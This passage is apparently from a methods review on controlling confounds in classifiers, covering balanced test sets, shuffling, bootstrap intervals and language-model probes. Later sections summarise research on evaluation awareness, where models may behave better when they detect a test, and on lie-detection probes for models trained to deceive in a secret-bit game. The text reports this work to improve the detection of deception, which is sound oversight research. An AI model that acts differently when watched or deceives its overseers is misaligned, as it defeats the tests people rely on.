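Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, left the training data confounded and chose test examples so that the confound and the target were nearly independent. In one experiment, they predicted fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from the brain scans of 608 adults aged 18 to 88. Age was the confound, and its correlation with fluid intelligence was −0.67. Their procedure removed people until a fifth remained and the correlation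 was −0.07 (a figure caption gives −0.007).

| Predictor and test data | Average error | Average error with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, ordinary test data | 4.10 | 6.05 |
| Brain scans, age and intelligence nearly unrelated | 4.31 | 4.60 |
| Age alone, ordinary test data | 4.03 | 5.70 |

The error from brain scans rose only from 4.10 to 4.31 points, but this understates the effect of age because the people in the new test set were easier to predict by guessing. The scans' advantage over shuffled labels fell from 1.95 points to 0.29, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). A score on balanced test data therefore needs a chance-level comparison on the same data. Predictions can still be much better than chance after balancing. When Chyzhyk and colleagues predicted age with head motion as the confound, the error on the isolating test set was 6.49 years, against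 15.21 with shuffled labels.

If the confound will be linked to the target in the same way when the classifier is used, they recommend leaving the training data alone and using the special test set to check that the classifier adds something beyond the confound. If the link is an accident of data collection, or if the aim is to interpret what the classifier has learned, they recommend changing the training as well.

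Repeated balanced test sets can overlap heavily. If a question has one H answer and 19 L answers, every balanced test set that includes the question contains the same H answer. Chyzhyk and colleagues found that pairs of their test sets shared 27% to 36% of their members on average, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. That was low enough for their purposes, but a value near 100% would mean that repeating the test adds almost no information.

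### Does subsampling make the test easier?

Snoek and colleagues raise a more serious objection to balancing test data. To balance their whole dataset of 217 people, they removed people until gender and brain size were no longer significantly correlated, which left 117 for one type of scan and 131 for another. Brain size alone had predicted gender with an F1 of about 0.8, so scores should have dropped once the correlation was removed, but in many of their analyses they rose.

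A simulation suggested that this happened because most of the cases removed by balancing were hard to classify. The researchers picked the one dataset out of 1,000 simulated ones in which balancing raised accuracy most, from 0.589 to 0.801. In that dataset, the classifier got 20% of the retained cases wrong and 75% of the discarded ones. They found a difference in the same direction in the brain scans, and concluded that subsampling was an inappropriate way to control for confounds. The 2019 journal version also favours removing the confound's effect within each fold, though it describes this more cautiously as the only method tested that "appears to" work.

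This objection applies less to question identity. Brain size is continuous, and the procedure selected people by it, so the men who remained were not a random sample. Per-question undersampling chooses at random among answers with the same question and label, so difficulty can't affect which of them stay. Balancing does change the mix of questions, and the surviving questions may be easier or harder than the rest, so an overall rise or fall in performance is not by itself evidence about the shortcut.

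Snoek and colleagues' comparison of kept and discarded cases is still a useful check. We can score both groups with models that were not trained on them, then compare accuracy within each question and label. A consistent gap would mean that the selection was not random, perhaps because someone chose the clearest recordings.

### Comparing answers to the same question

AUROC needs separate treatment because it can reward the question even when nobody chooses a threshold. On the five-question data, the question-only score had a pooled AUROC of 0.84 but a within-question AUROC of 0.5. The within-question figure averages the AUROCs of the separate questions, weighted by their numbers of H–L pairs:

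AUROC_within = Σ n_qH · n_qL · A_q / Σ n_qH · n_qL,

where A_q is the AUROC for question q alone. Questions A and B supply 75 pairs each, C supplies 100, and D and E supply none.

Balanced test data also brings the pooled AUROC of a question-only score to 0.5, because each question is equally common among H and L answers. But pooled and within-question AUROC can still differ for other classifiers. Suppose the H and L answers to question A score 0.8 and 0.7, and those to question B score 0.3 and 0.2. The within-question AUROC is 1, but the pooled AUROC is 0.75 because the H answer to B scores below the L answer to A. The pooled AUROC is more relevant if the classifier will use one threshold for every question.

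Cross-validation can distort the within-question AUROC. In the unbalanced data, holding out an H answer to A leaves 14 H answers out of 19, while holding out an L answer leaves 15 out of 19. If a separately trained question-only model scores each held-out answer, every L answer scores higher than every H answer, and the AUROC for question A is 0 instead of 0.5. We can avoid this by comparing only answers that the same trained model has scored, or by balancing every training fold.

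The number of pairs is also a poor measure of how much evidence there is. If the 60 answers to A, B and C were independent and a classifier had learned nothing, its within-question AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.08 and would fall between 0.34 and 0.66 in 95% of experiments. Questions with many answers also get disproportionate weight, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of answers. For example, C has a third of these answers but 40% of the pairs. Reporting the numbers of mixed questions, answers and pairs lets readers judge how much the result depends on a few questions.

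When each question has only one answer, researchers can compare answers to different questions of similar difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* did this, and its AUROCs, averaged over four language models and nine benchmarks, fell only slightly.

| Confidence estimate | All answers | Difficulty held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Past success rate on similar tasks | 0.83 | 0.78 |
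| Past success rate combined with revised stated confidence | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The effect of balancing varied widely between benchmarks. The combined estimate's AUROC barely changed on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions (0.837 to 0.833), but fell from 0.865 to 0.722 on LiveCodeBench, the programming benchmark. The words of a LiveCodeBench task had been a good predictor of success for other models, so it makes sense that difficulty contributed more there.

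The combined estimate stayed above 0.5 in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash on LiveCodeBench, where the model solved 89% of the tasks and few tasks were of intermediate difficulty. This left few comparable pairs, so the poor score is weak evidence that the estimate failed.

### A question-only baseline

A question-only baseline should go through the same steps as the real classifier, including the split and the balancing. Görgen and colleagues call this the "same analysis approach". They replaced their imaging data with variables from the experiment's design and ran the unchanged analysis on each one. The condition gave the expected 100% accuracy, and the run number gave 50%. The trial's position gave 0%, which revealed the reverse shortcut. A t-test on reaction times had not detected the problem, even though the reaction times also depended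 only on position.

For set questions, the check is to give the classifier a code for each question instead of the features of the response. In the five-question data, the classifier should then score about 75% when the training and test data are natural, and about 50% when both are balanced. A score far below 50% on balanced data points to a mistake in the split. Researchers can run the check before collecting any responses, as soon as they know which questions will occur under which condition.

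*Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* used a fuller set of comparisons to assess undersampling and two other corrections. Besides predicting alcohol misuse from brain scans, the researchers predicted the confounds (sex and recruitment site) from the scans, and alcohol misuse from the confounds. The equivalent tests here would predict the question from the response and the label from the question. Balancing should bring only the label prediction to chance, since the response may still identify the question as clearly as before.

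The same approach can check other features of the design, such as how many answers go into each example. In an experiment that Görgen and colleagues analysed, people pressed a left button 12 times per run and a right button three times, and the classifier received one summary of brain activity for each button. It seemed to detect which button people had pressed from regions across the brain within two seconds of the press, although the blood-flow signal should have taken at least four. A summary of three presses is noisier than a summary of 12, and the classifier could use that difference. With 12 presses of each button, no cluster of brain activity in the first two seconds remained significant after correction for multiple tests. A classifier of whole interviews could make the same mistake if the interviews with one label contained more answers.

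### Shuffling labels within questions

An ordinary shuffle mixes labels across the whole dataset, which breaks their link with both the question and the response. Shuffling labels only among answers to the same question keeps their link with the question. Question A still has 15 H answers and five L answers after every shuffle, but the labels are randomly assigned among those 20 answers. Retraining and retesting on many such shuffles gives the range of scores to expect if the response held no evidence about the label beyond what the question provides.

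*Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning predictions* (2018) used this method to test whether a classifier had learned anything beyond a confound, and used the average shuffled score to measure how much the classifier had learned from the confound. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) used the two kinds of shuffle to estimate what the score would have been without confounding.

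Shuffling is more reliable as a test for a confound than as a measure of its influence. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders on mobile health diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla et al., 2019) showed that this kind of shuffle measures a confound's influence correctly only if the confound accounts for the whole association between features and labels. One likely reason is that a classifier trained on shuffled labels can rely on different features from the original. If the original relied on the voice, shuffling removes that signal, so the new classifier may learn the question instead. The shuffled score then reflects the shortcut that was available, not how much the original classifier used it.

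Subtracting the shuffled score can also understate what the response contributes. In the earlier example, the combined classifier scored 79% on natural data. Shuffling within questions would lower its score to about 75%, which comes from the question alone. The difference is only 4 percentage points, although the voice alone was right 65% of the time. With balanced training and test data, the shuffled score should be near 50%, which makes the comparison easier to interpret.

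Too few shuffles make the test useless. If K is the number of shuffles, the usual p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1).

With 100 shuffles, the p-value can't go below 1/101, or about 0.01. Yen tested 21 layers of the model and corrected for the number of tests, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 21, so even a perfect result would have had a corrected p-value of at least about 0.21. With 1,000 shuffles, the minimum would have been about 0.02.

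Shuffling answers one at a time also treats them as independent. If all of a speaker's answers in a session share a label and sound alike, the shuffled scores will vary too little and the p-value will be too small. Where the design allows it, the shuffle should move a session's answers together.

### Intervals for questions and speakers

Small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2018) estimates error bars of about ±10 percentage points for 100 samples and warns that the variation between folds strongly underestimates them. The variation between random undersampling draws doesn't measure this uncertainty either, because the same people and questions appear in every test and only the discarded training answers change.

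Repeated answers from one speaker make the uncertainty larger. If every speaker contributes m answers, and the correlation between the classifier's successes on two answers from the same speaker is ρ, the variance of the accuracy grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 19 speakers, 24 answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.3, so the 456 answers carry about as much information as 138 independent ones. Answers to the same question can be correlated too, because a classifier may handle some questions better than others.

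A *bootstrap* interval can allow for variation across both speakers and questions. We draw speakers at random with replacement until we have as many as in the original data, and do the same with questions. We weight each answer by the number of times we drew its speaker multiplied by the number of times we drew its question, then recalculate the score. We repeat this a few thousand times and use the range of the middle 95% of scores as the interval.

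How much resampling by group widens a confidence interval depends on the data. Yen resampled by the person each text was about and got an interval of 0.866 to 0.939 for one AUROC, almost the same as the 0.863 to 0.940 from resampling single claims. The 67 positive examples concerned 63 different people, so there was little repetition. In the distrust data, where each speaker answered many questions and each question had many speakers, the difference could be much larger.

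The method needs a reasonable number of questions. The five-question data has only three mixed questions, and drawing three from three with replacement gives only ten different combinations. An interval based on so few combinations provides little information about new questions. It would be better to resample only the speakers and state that the result applies to these three questions.

Even a narrow interval doesn't establish that a probe has found the intended signal. One of Yen's probes, trained on NQ-Swap, separated two kinds of claim in a different task with an AUROC of 0.98 (interval 0.96 to 0.99). Yen also scored the same claims along random directions in the model's activations, and the middle 95% of those AUROCs ran from 0.09 to 0.91. After correction for the number of layers, the probe beat random directions only at the model's last layer, and even that result depended on how Yen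 drew the random directions.

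## What per-question balancing cannot remove

Per-question balancing stops a classifier from predicting the label from the question alone. But answers to the same question can still differ in ways that correlate with the label but are not what the classifier is meant to detect. With language models, one such difference is whether the model believes its own answer.

### Right answers and believed answers

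Lu's pairs, with one right and one wrong answer to each question, are perfectly balanced by question. After each answer, Lu asked the model in a separate turn whether it believed the answer was correct, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". A probability of at least 0.7 for "Yes" counted as endorsing the answer, and 0.3 or less counted as rejecting it. The activations came from the last token of the answer, before the model had received this second question. These are the counts for Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics:

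| | Model endorses its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2,139 | 168 |
| Wrong answer | 1,719 | 588 |

Each row adds up to 2,307, but the model endorsed 93% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones. A rule that labeled every endorsed answer "right" and every rejected answer "wrong" would therefore be correct 59% of the time. Across four models and two subjects (mathematics and film roles), the same rule would be correct for 55% to 75% of answers. A probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones could therefore be detecting the model's opinion of its answer.

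The two explanations lead to opposite predictions for answers the model misjudges. A probe of correctness should score right answers the model rejected above wrong answers it endorsed, and a probe of the model's opinion should do the reverse. Lu's simplest probe was the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, which cancels any fixed offset from the question. Lu trained it on one subject and tested it on the other. The table shows the chance that a wrong but endorsed answer scored above a right but rejected one.

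| Model | Trained on mathematics, tested on films | Trained on films, tested on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.87 | 0.69 |

All eight figures are significantly above 0.5, so on these answers the probe followed the model's opinion, even though its training did not use that opinion.

Lu did the equivalent of balancing the model's judgement too, by comparing right and wrong answers that had received the same judgement and giving endorsed and rejected answers equal weight. This didn't help. The new probe's AUROC for correctness on the misjudged answers was below chance in all eight transfers between subjects (0.17 to 0.44). On new questions from the same subject, it was above chance only for Llama in mathematics (0.69). A probe built to detect the judgement, with correctness held constant, predicted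 the judgement in all eight transfers (AUROC 0.57 to 0.93). Neither the length of the responses nor the probability the model had given them explained the difference.

One possible reason is that two categories are too coarse to hold the model's opinion constant. If the model is slightly more confident in the right answers it endorses than in the wrong ones, comparing only endorsed answers does not remove that difference.

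The test is also harsher than it looks, because it uses only answers that the model misjudged. Suppose the activations contain useful but imperfect evidence of correctness, and the model bases its judgement on that evidence. The evidence would be misleading for the answers the model misjudged, so even an ideal probe of it would score below 0.5 on them. When Lu included all the answers and compared answers to the same question with each other, holding the model's judgement constant, right answers tended to score higher than wrong ones, although judgement had the larger effect in every transfer. So the probes picked up some information about correctness, but they were a poor check on the model's judgement.

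These results apply only to Lu's selected sample of mixed questions and confident judgements. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the probes were differences between averages. Larger models or more flexible probes might give different results.

### When every prompt has only one label

Lu could compare right and wrong answers because the models gave both to the same question. Research on *evaluation awareness*, a language model's ability to tell that it is being tested, often lacks this overlap. A model with this ability may behave better in tests than in ordinary use, which would make the tests misleading. Researchers often look for it by comparing benchmark questions, all labeled "test", with messages from real users, all labeled "ordinary use". Every prompt is then one-sided, so per-question undersampling would discard all the data.

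Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained several probes of Llama-3.3-70B. Their preferred probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for prompt length and 0.60 for the number of special characters. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features. But length was a weak baseline for programming tasks and may be weak here too. They also noticed that prompts the probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that it could classify real users' mathematics questions as tests.

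Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from purpose by testing all four combinations of the two. The structured test prompts came from three benchmarks, and the free-form user messages came from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations. To create the two missing combinations, Devbunova had a language model rewrite user messages as benchmark-style questions, and used the opening lines of dialogues from another benchmark as free-form test prompts. Devbunova then trained one probe of Llama-3.1-8B on the usual benchmark questions and user messages, and another on all four combinations.

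| Prompts | Usual training: classified as tests | All four combinations: classified as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test, structured | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use, structured | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe classified prompts almost entirely by format. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two sets of training prompts. Rewriting user messages in a formal tone without changing their structure had almost no effect.

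The second probe's success is harder to interpret. The opening line of a dialogue contains little sign that anyone is testing the model, yet the probe classified all of these lines as tests. It may have learned to identify each prompt's source, since the prompts used to train and evaluate it came from the same sources. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests, which also suggests that the second probe had not learned a general sign of testing. A stronger experiment would use several sources for each combination and hold out whole sources for evaluation.

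*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used Devbunova's prompts to test whether models themselves could tell tests from ordinary use. The best AUROC was 0.622, compared with 0.714 on ordinary transcripts, where format and purpose were not separated. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about chance. The paper also reports that probes kept AUROCs above 0.98 under rewrites that pushed the models' own judgements below chance. The probes may have detected the prompts' purpose, or traces of the prompts' source that survived the rewriting.

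Even when the training prompts are matched, format differences in the test data can still affect a probe's score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) built probes from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. The AUROC at the best layer exceeded 0.7 in all six models. But the test data were benchmark questions and real users' messages, which also differ in format, so format could have contributed to the scores.

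### Two labels that never differ

A truth probe can have the same problem even when its training labels are perfectly balanced. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which the system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and someone asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and tell a rival the opposite. On every ally trial, the true bit is also the answer that the game requires. A probe trained only on these trials, which seem a natural choice because the model is honest there, could therefore have learned to detect either one. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. Undersampling and reweighting can't help, because the training set has no trials on which the two labels differ.

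On rival trials, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth. Every pair of trials that the probe ranks correctly by truth is therefore in the wrong order by required answer, and

AUROC_truth + AUROC_required = 1.

A truth score near 0 is the same result as a required-answer score near 1, so it doesn't show that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it gave false answers on every rival trial. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for truth over three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same test trials. With equal numbers of ally and rival trials, the game requires each answer equally often whatever the true bit is, so the required answer alone no longer predicts the truth.

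The second probe also had about twice as much training data, and Jayabahu didn't compare the methods on equal amounts of data. Another experiment gives clearer evidence of the ambiguity. Two probes of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on ally trials under differently worded instructions, both classified held-out ally trials perfectly. On the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Testing on more ally trials would not have revealed this difference.

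Training on both kinds of trial requires labelled examples of deception, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have. Because the prompt states the secret bit, the probe may also have achieved its perfect score by detecting a copy of that bit rather than anything like a belief.

### Creating matched prompts

When true and false answers never share a prompt, researchers have to create that overlap. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers from three language models. Half were true answers from the ordinary assistant, and half were false answers from personas such as a committed flat-earther, so the system prompt alone was enough to predict which answers were true. The researchers therefore placed both answers to each question under the same persona prompt, as if the model had given both in that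 role. Many of the eight existing probes they tested then failed.

In the matched prompts, however, true answers were now less likely and less compliant than false ones. A model told to play a flat-earther, for example, is unlikely to say that the Earth is round, and would be disobeying its instructions if it did. A probe that tracked likelihood or compliance would therefore rank false answers above true ones.

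To find out which confounds mattered, von Klinski and colleagues built three more test sets in which truth conflicted with likelihood, compliance or the persona's private belief, one per set. In the compliance test, for example, a model had to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer "(13)" broke the rule, while the false answer "[11]" followed it. They built these conflicts into the test sets instead of selecting answers the model had misjudged, as Lu did.

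Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three and did best on the persona data. This suggests that adding the missing combinations to the training data can work, although the researchers designed the probe after seeing how the others failed.

### Balancing everything

Matching one property can expose or create another confound, but Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing every property at once would leave nothing to learn. They give the example of a sentiment classifier trained on four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the sentiment. But the classifier could memorise the four phrases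 and then misjudge "not very good" because it contains "very good".

Balancing pairs of words as well would prevent this, but it would also remove the evidence that "not" reverses the meaning of "good". More generally, if every combination of words up to the length of the longest text is equally common with both labels, even a complete text gives no information about its label.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some correlations are worth keeping. Someone who asks who the US president is, without mentioning a year, probably means the current one, and a model needs default assumptions like this. They recommend training data with richer contexts, such as negation and sarcasm, and models that can abstain, rather than more balancing. In one example, a sentiment classifier was 99.99% confident that a review was positive when the writer had said only that the film was surprisingly different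 from what they expected.

They accept that balancing can remove some misleading correlations and improve generalisation, and they make an exception for social stereotypes, which models should not use as defaults. Their impossibility argument is much weaker against per-question balancing, which targets one known variable and leaves the response free to predict the label. But the argument still implies that balancing the questions does not prove a classifier has no other shortcut, and someone still has to decide which correlations are unwanted.

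### How the label arises

That decision depends partly on cause and effect. Schrouff and colleagues derive conditions under which balanced training gives the best classifier for data where the link between confound and label may change. For question data, the part of the response that the question doesn't affect must contain all the information the response gives about the label in the balanced data, and it must be unrelated to the question once the label is known. Both conditions are plausible if sleeplessness slows people's speech and an experimenter happened to ask certain questions more often on sleepless days.

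The conditions fail if the question and the label jointly determine a feature. In one version of the digit experiment, the label and the confound were each coded as 0 or 1, and the strip of noise had one colour if at least one of them was 1 and the other colour if both were 0. Even when the label and confound are balanced, a classifier that uses only the colour can be right three times out of four. The trained network's accuracy was 90.3% on such images but 67.2% on images where the colour no longer depended on the label, and 0% on the worst group. Speech could have a similar pattern. If a long question and distrust can each cause a long pause, pauses will indicate distrust only in answers to short questions, and how well they predict it overall will depend on the mix of questions.

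When the response helps determine the label, as it does when the label is correctness, balancing can also create a correlation that was not in the original data. Suppose a model is equally careful on all questions on average, and its answer is right if it is careful enough for the question's difficulty. Right answers to hard questions then come from its most careful attempts, and wrong answers to easy questions come from its least careful ones. If we keep equal numbers of right and wrong answers to every question, the attempts we keep will be more careful on average for hard questions than for easy ones.

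Combining balancing with another correction can therefore backfire. Schrouff and colleagues trained a classifier to label reviews as helpful or unhelpful and penalised predictions that varied with the confound. On the original data, a strong enough penalty made accuracy stable when the confound's link to the label changed, but on balanced data a moderate penalty made it less stable.

Balancing can help a great deal even when the conditions don't fully hold. In photographs of celebrities, about 7% of the people labelled male had blond hair, compared with half of everyone else. Balancing hair colour and gender raised the worst group's accuracy at recognising blond hair from 31.4% to 67.4%. Starting with a network pretrained on other images raised it to 72.6%, still well below the overall accuracy of 87.4%. Schrouff and colleagues suspect another confound and advise against balancing by default.

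### When imbalance helps

Recent evidence suggests that balancing can make the real pattern harder to learn. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, on lists of five whole numbers. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They counted a training run as successful if the network ever reached 100% accuracy on lists where the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

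| Training lists where the shortcut was right | Successful runs: one layer, one attention head | Successful runs: two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

Chou and Hoang suggest that the larger network learns the shortcut quickly, after which the lists that fit it have little further effect on training. The exceptions then dominate and push the network towards the real rule. With balanced data, neither group dominates. Their measurements during training fit this explanation, but they did not intervene in training to test it.

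This is a weak reason to leave questions skewed in a small study of speech. The networks trained on 16,384 noise-free examples for 15,000 passes, while a few hundred recordings may contain only faint signs of distrust. Some of the successes were also temporary. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 larger networks succeeded at some point in training on the 90% data, but 15 of those later returned to relying mostly on the shortcut.

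### New questions and new people

Even if question identity is the only confound, balancing does not guarantee that a classifier will work on new questions. Let Δ_q be the average difference between H and L answers to question q across all the features. On balanced data, with m_q answers of each label to question q, the simplest linear probe uses the direction

w = Σ m_q Δ_q / Σ m_q.

The average gap between the scores of H and L answers to a new question is then w · Δ_new. Balancing removes the questions' fixed offsets from w but does not change Δ_new. If distrust lengthens pauses in answers to two-part questions but only raises the pitch of answers to short ones, a probe trained on two-part questions will not detect it in answers to short ones. If distrust shortens pauses in answers to some new question, the probe will tend to rank those answers in the wrong order.

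Jayabahu found a failure like this. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials detected a stated secret bit perfectly. Jayabahu then tested them, without retraining, on a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. For one Gemma model, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Probes trained on the new version reached 1.000, so the information was present, but the original probes used the wrong direction to detect it. Probes transferred much better between differently worded versions of the same comparison. A probe trained on two wordings scored 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two in later layers.

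The effect of the label can also differ between people, and the distrust classifier failed on 12 other laboratory volunteers despite balanced training. More recordings of the same people answering the same questions would make the estimate of w more precise, but finding out whether it works elsewhere requires other people and other kinds of question.
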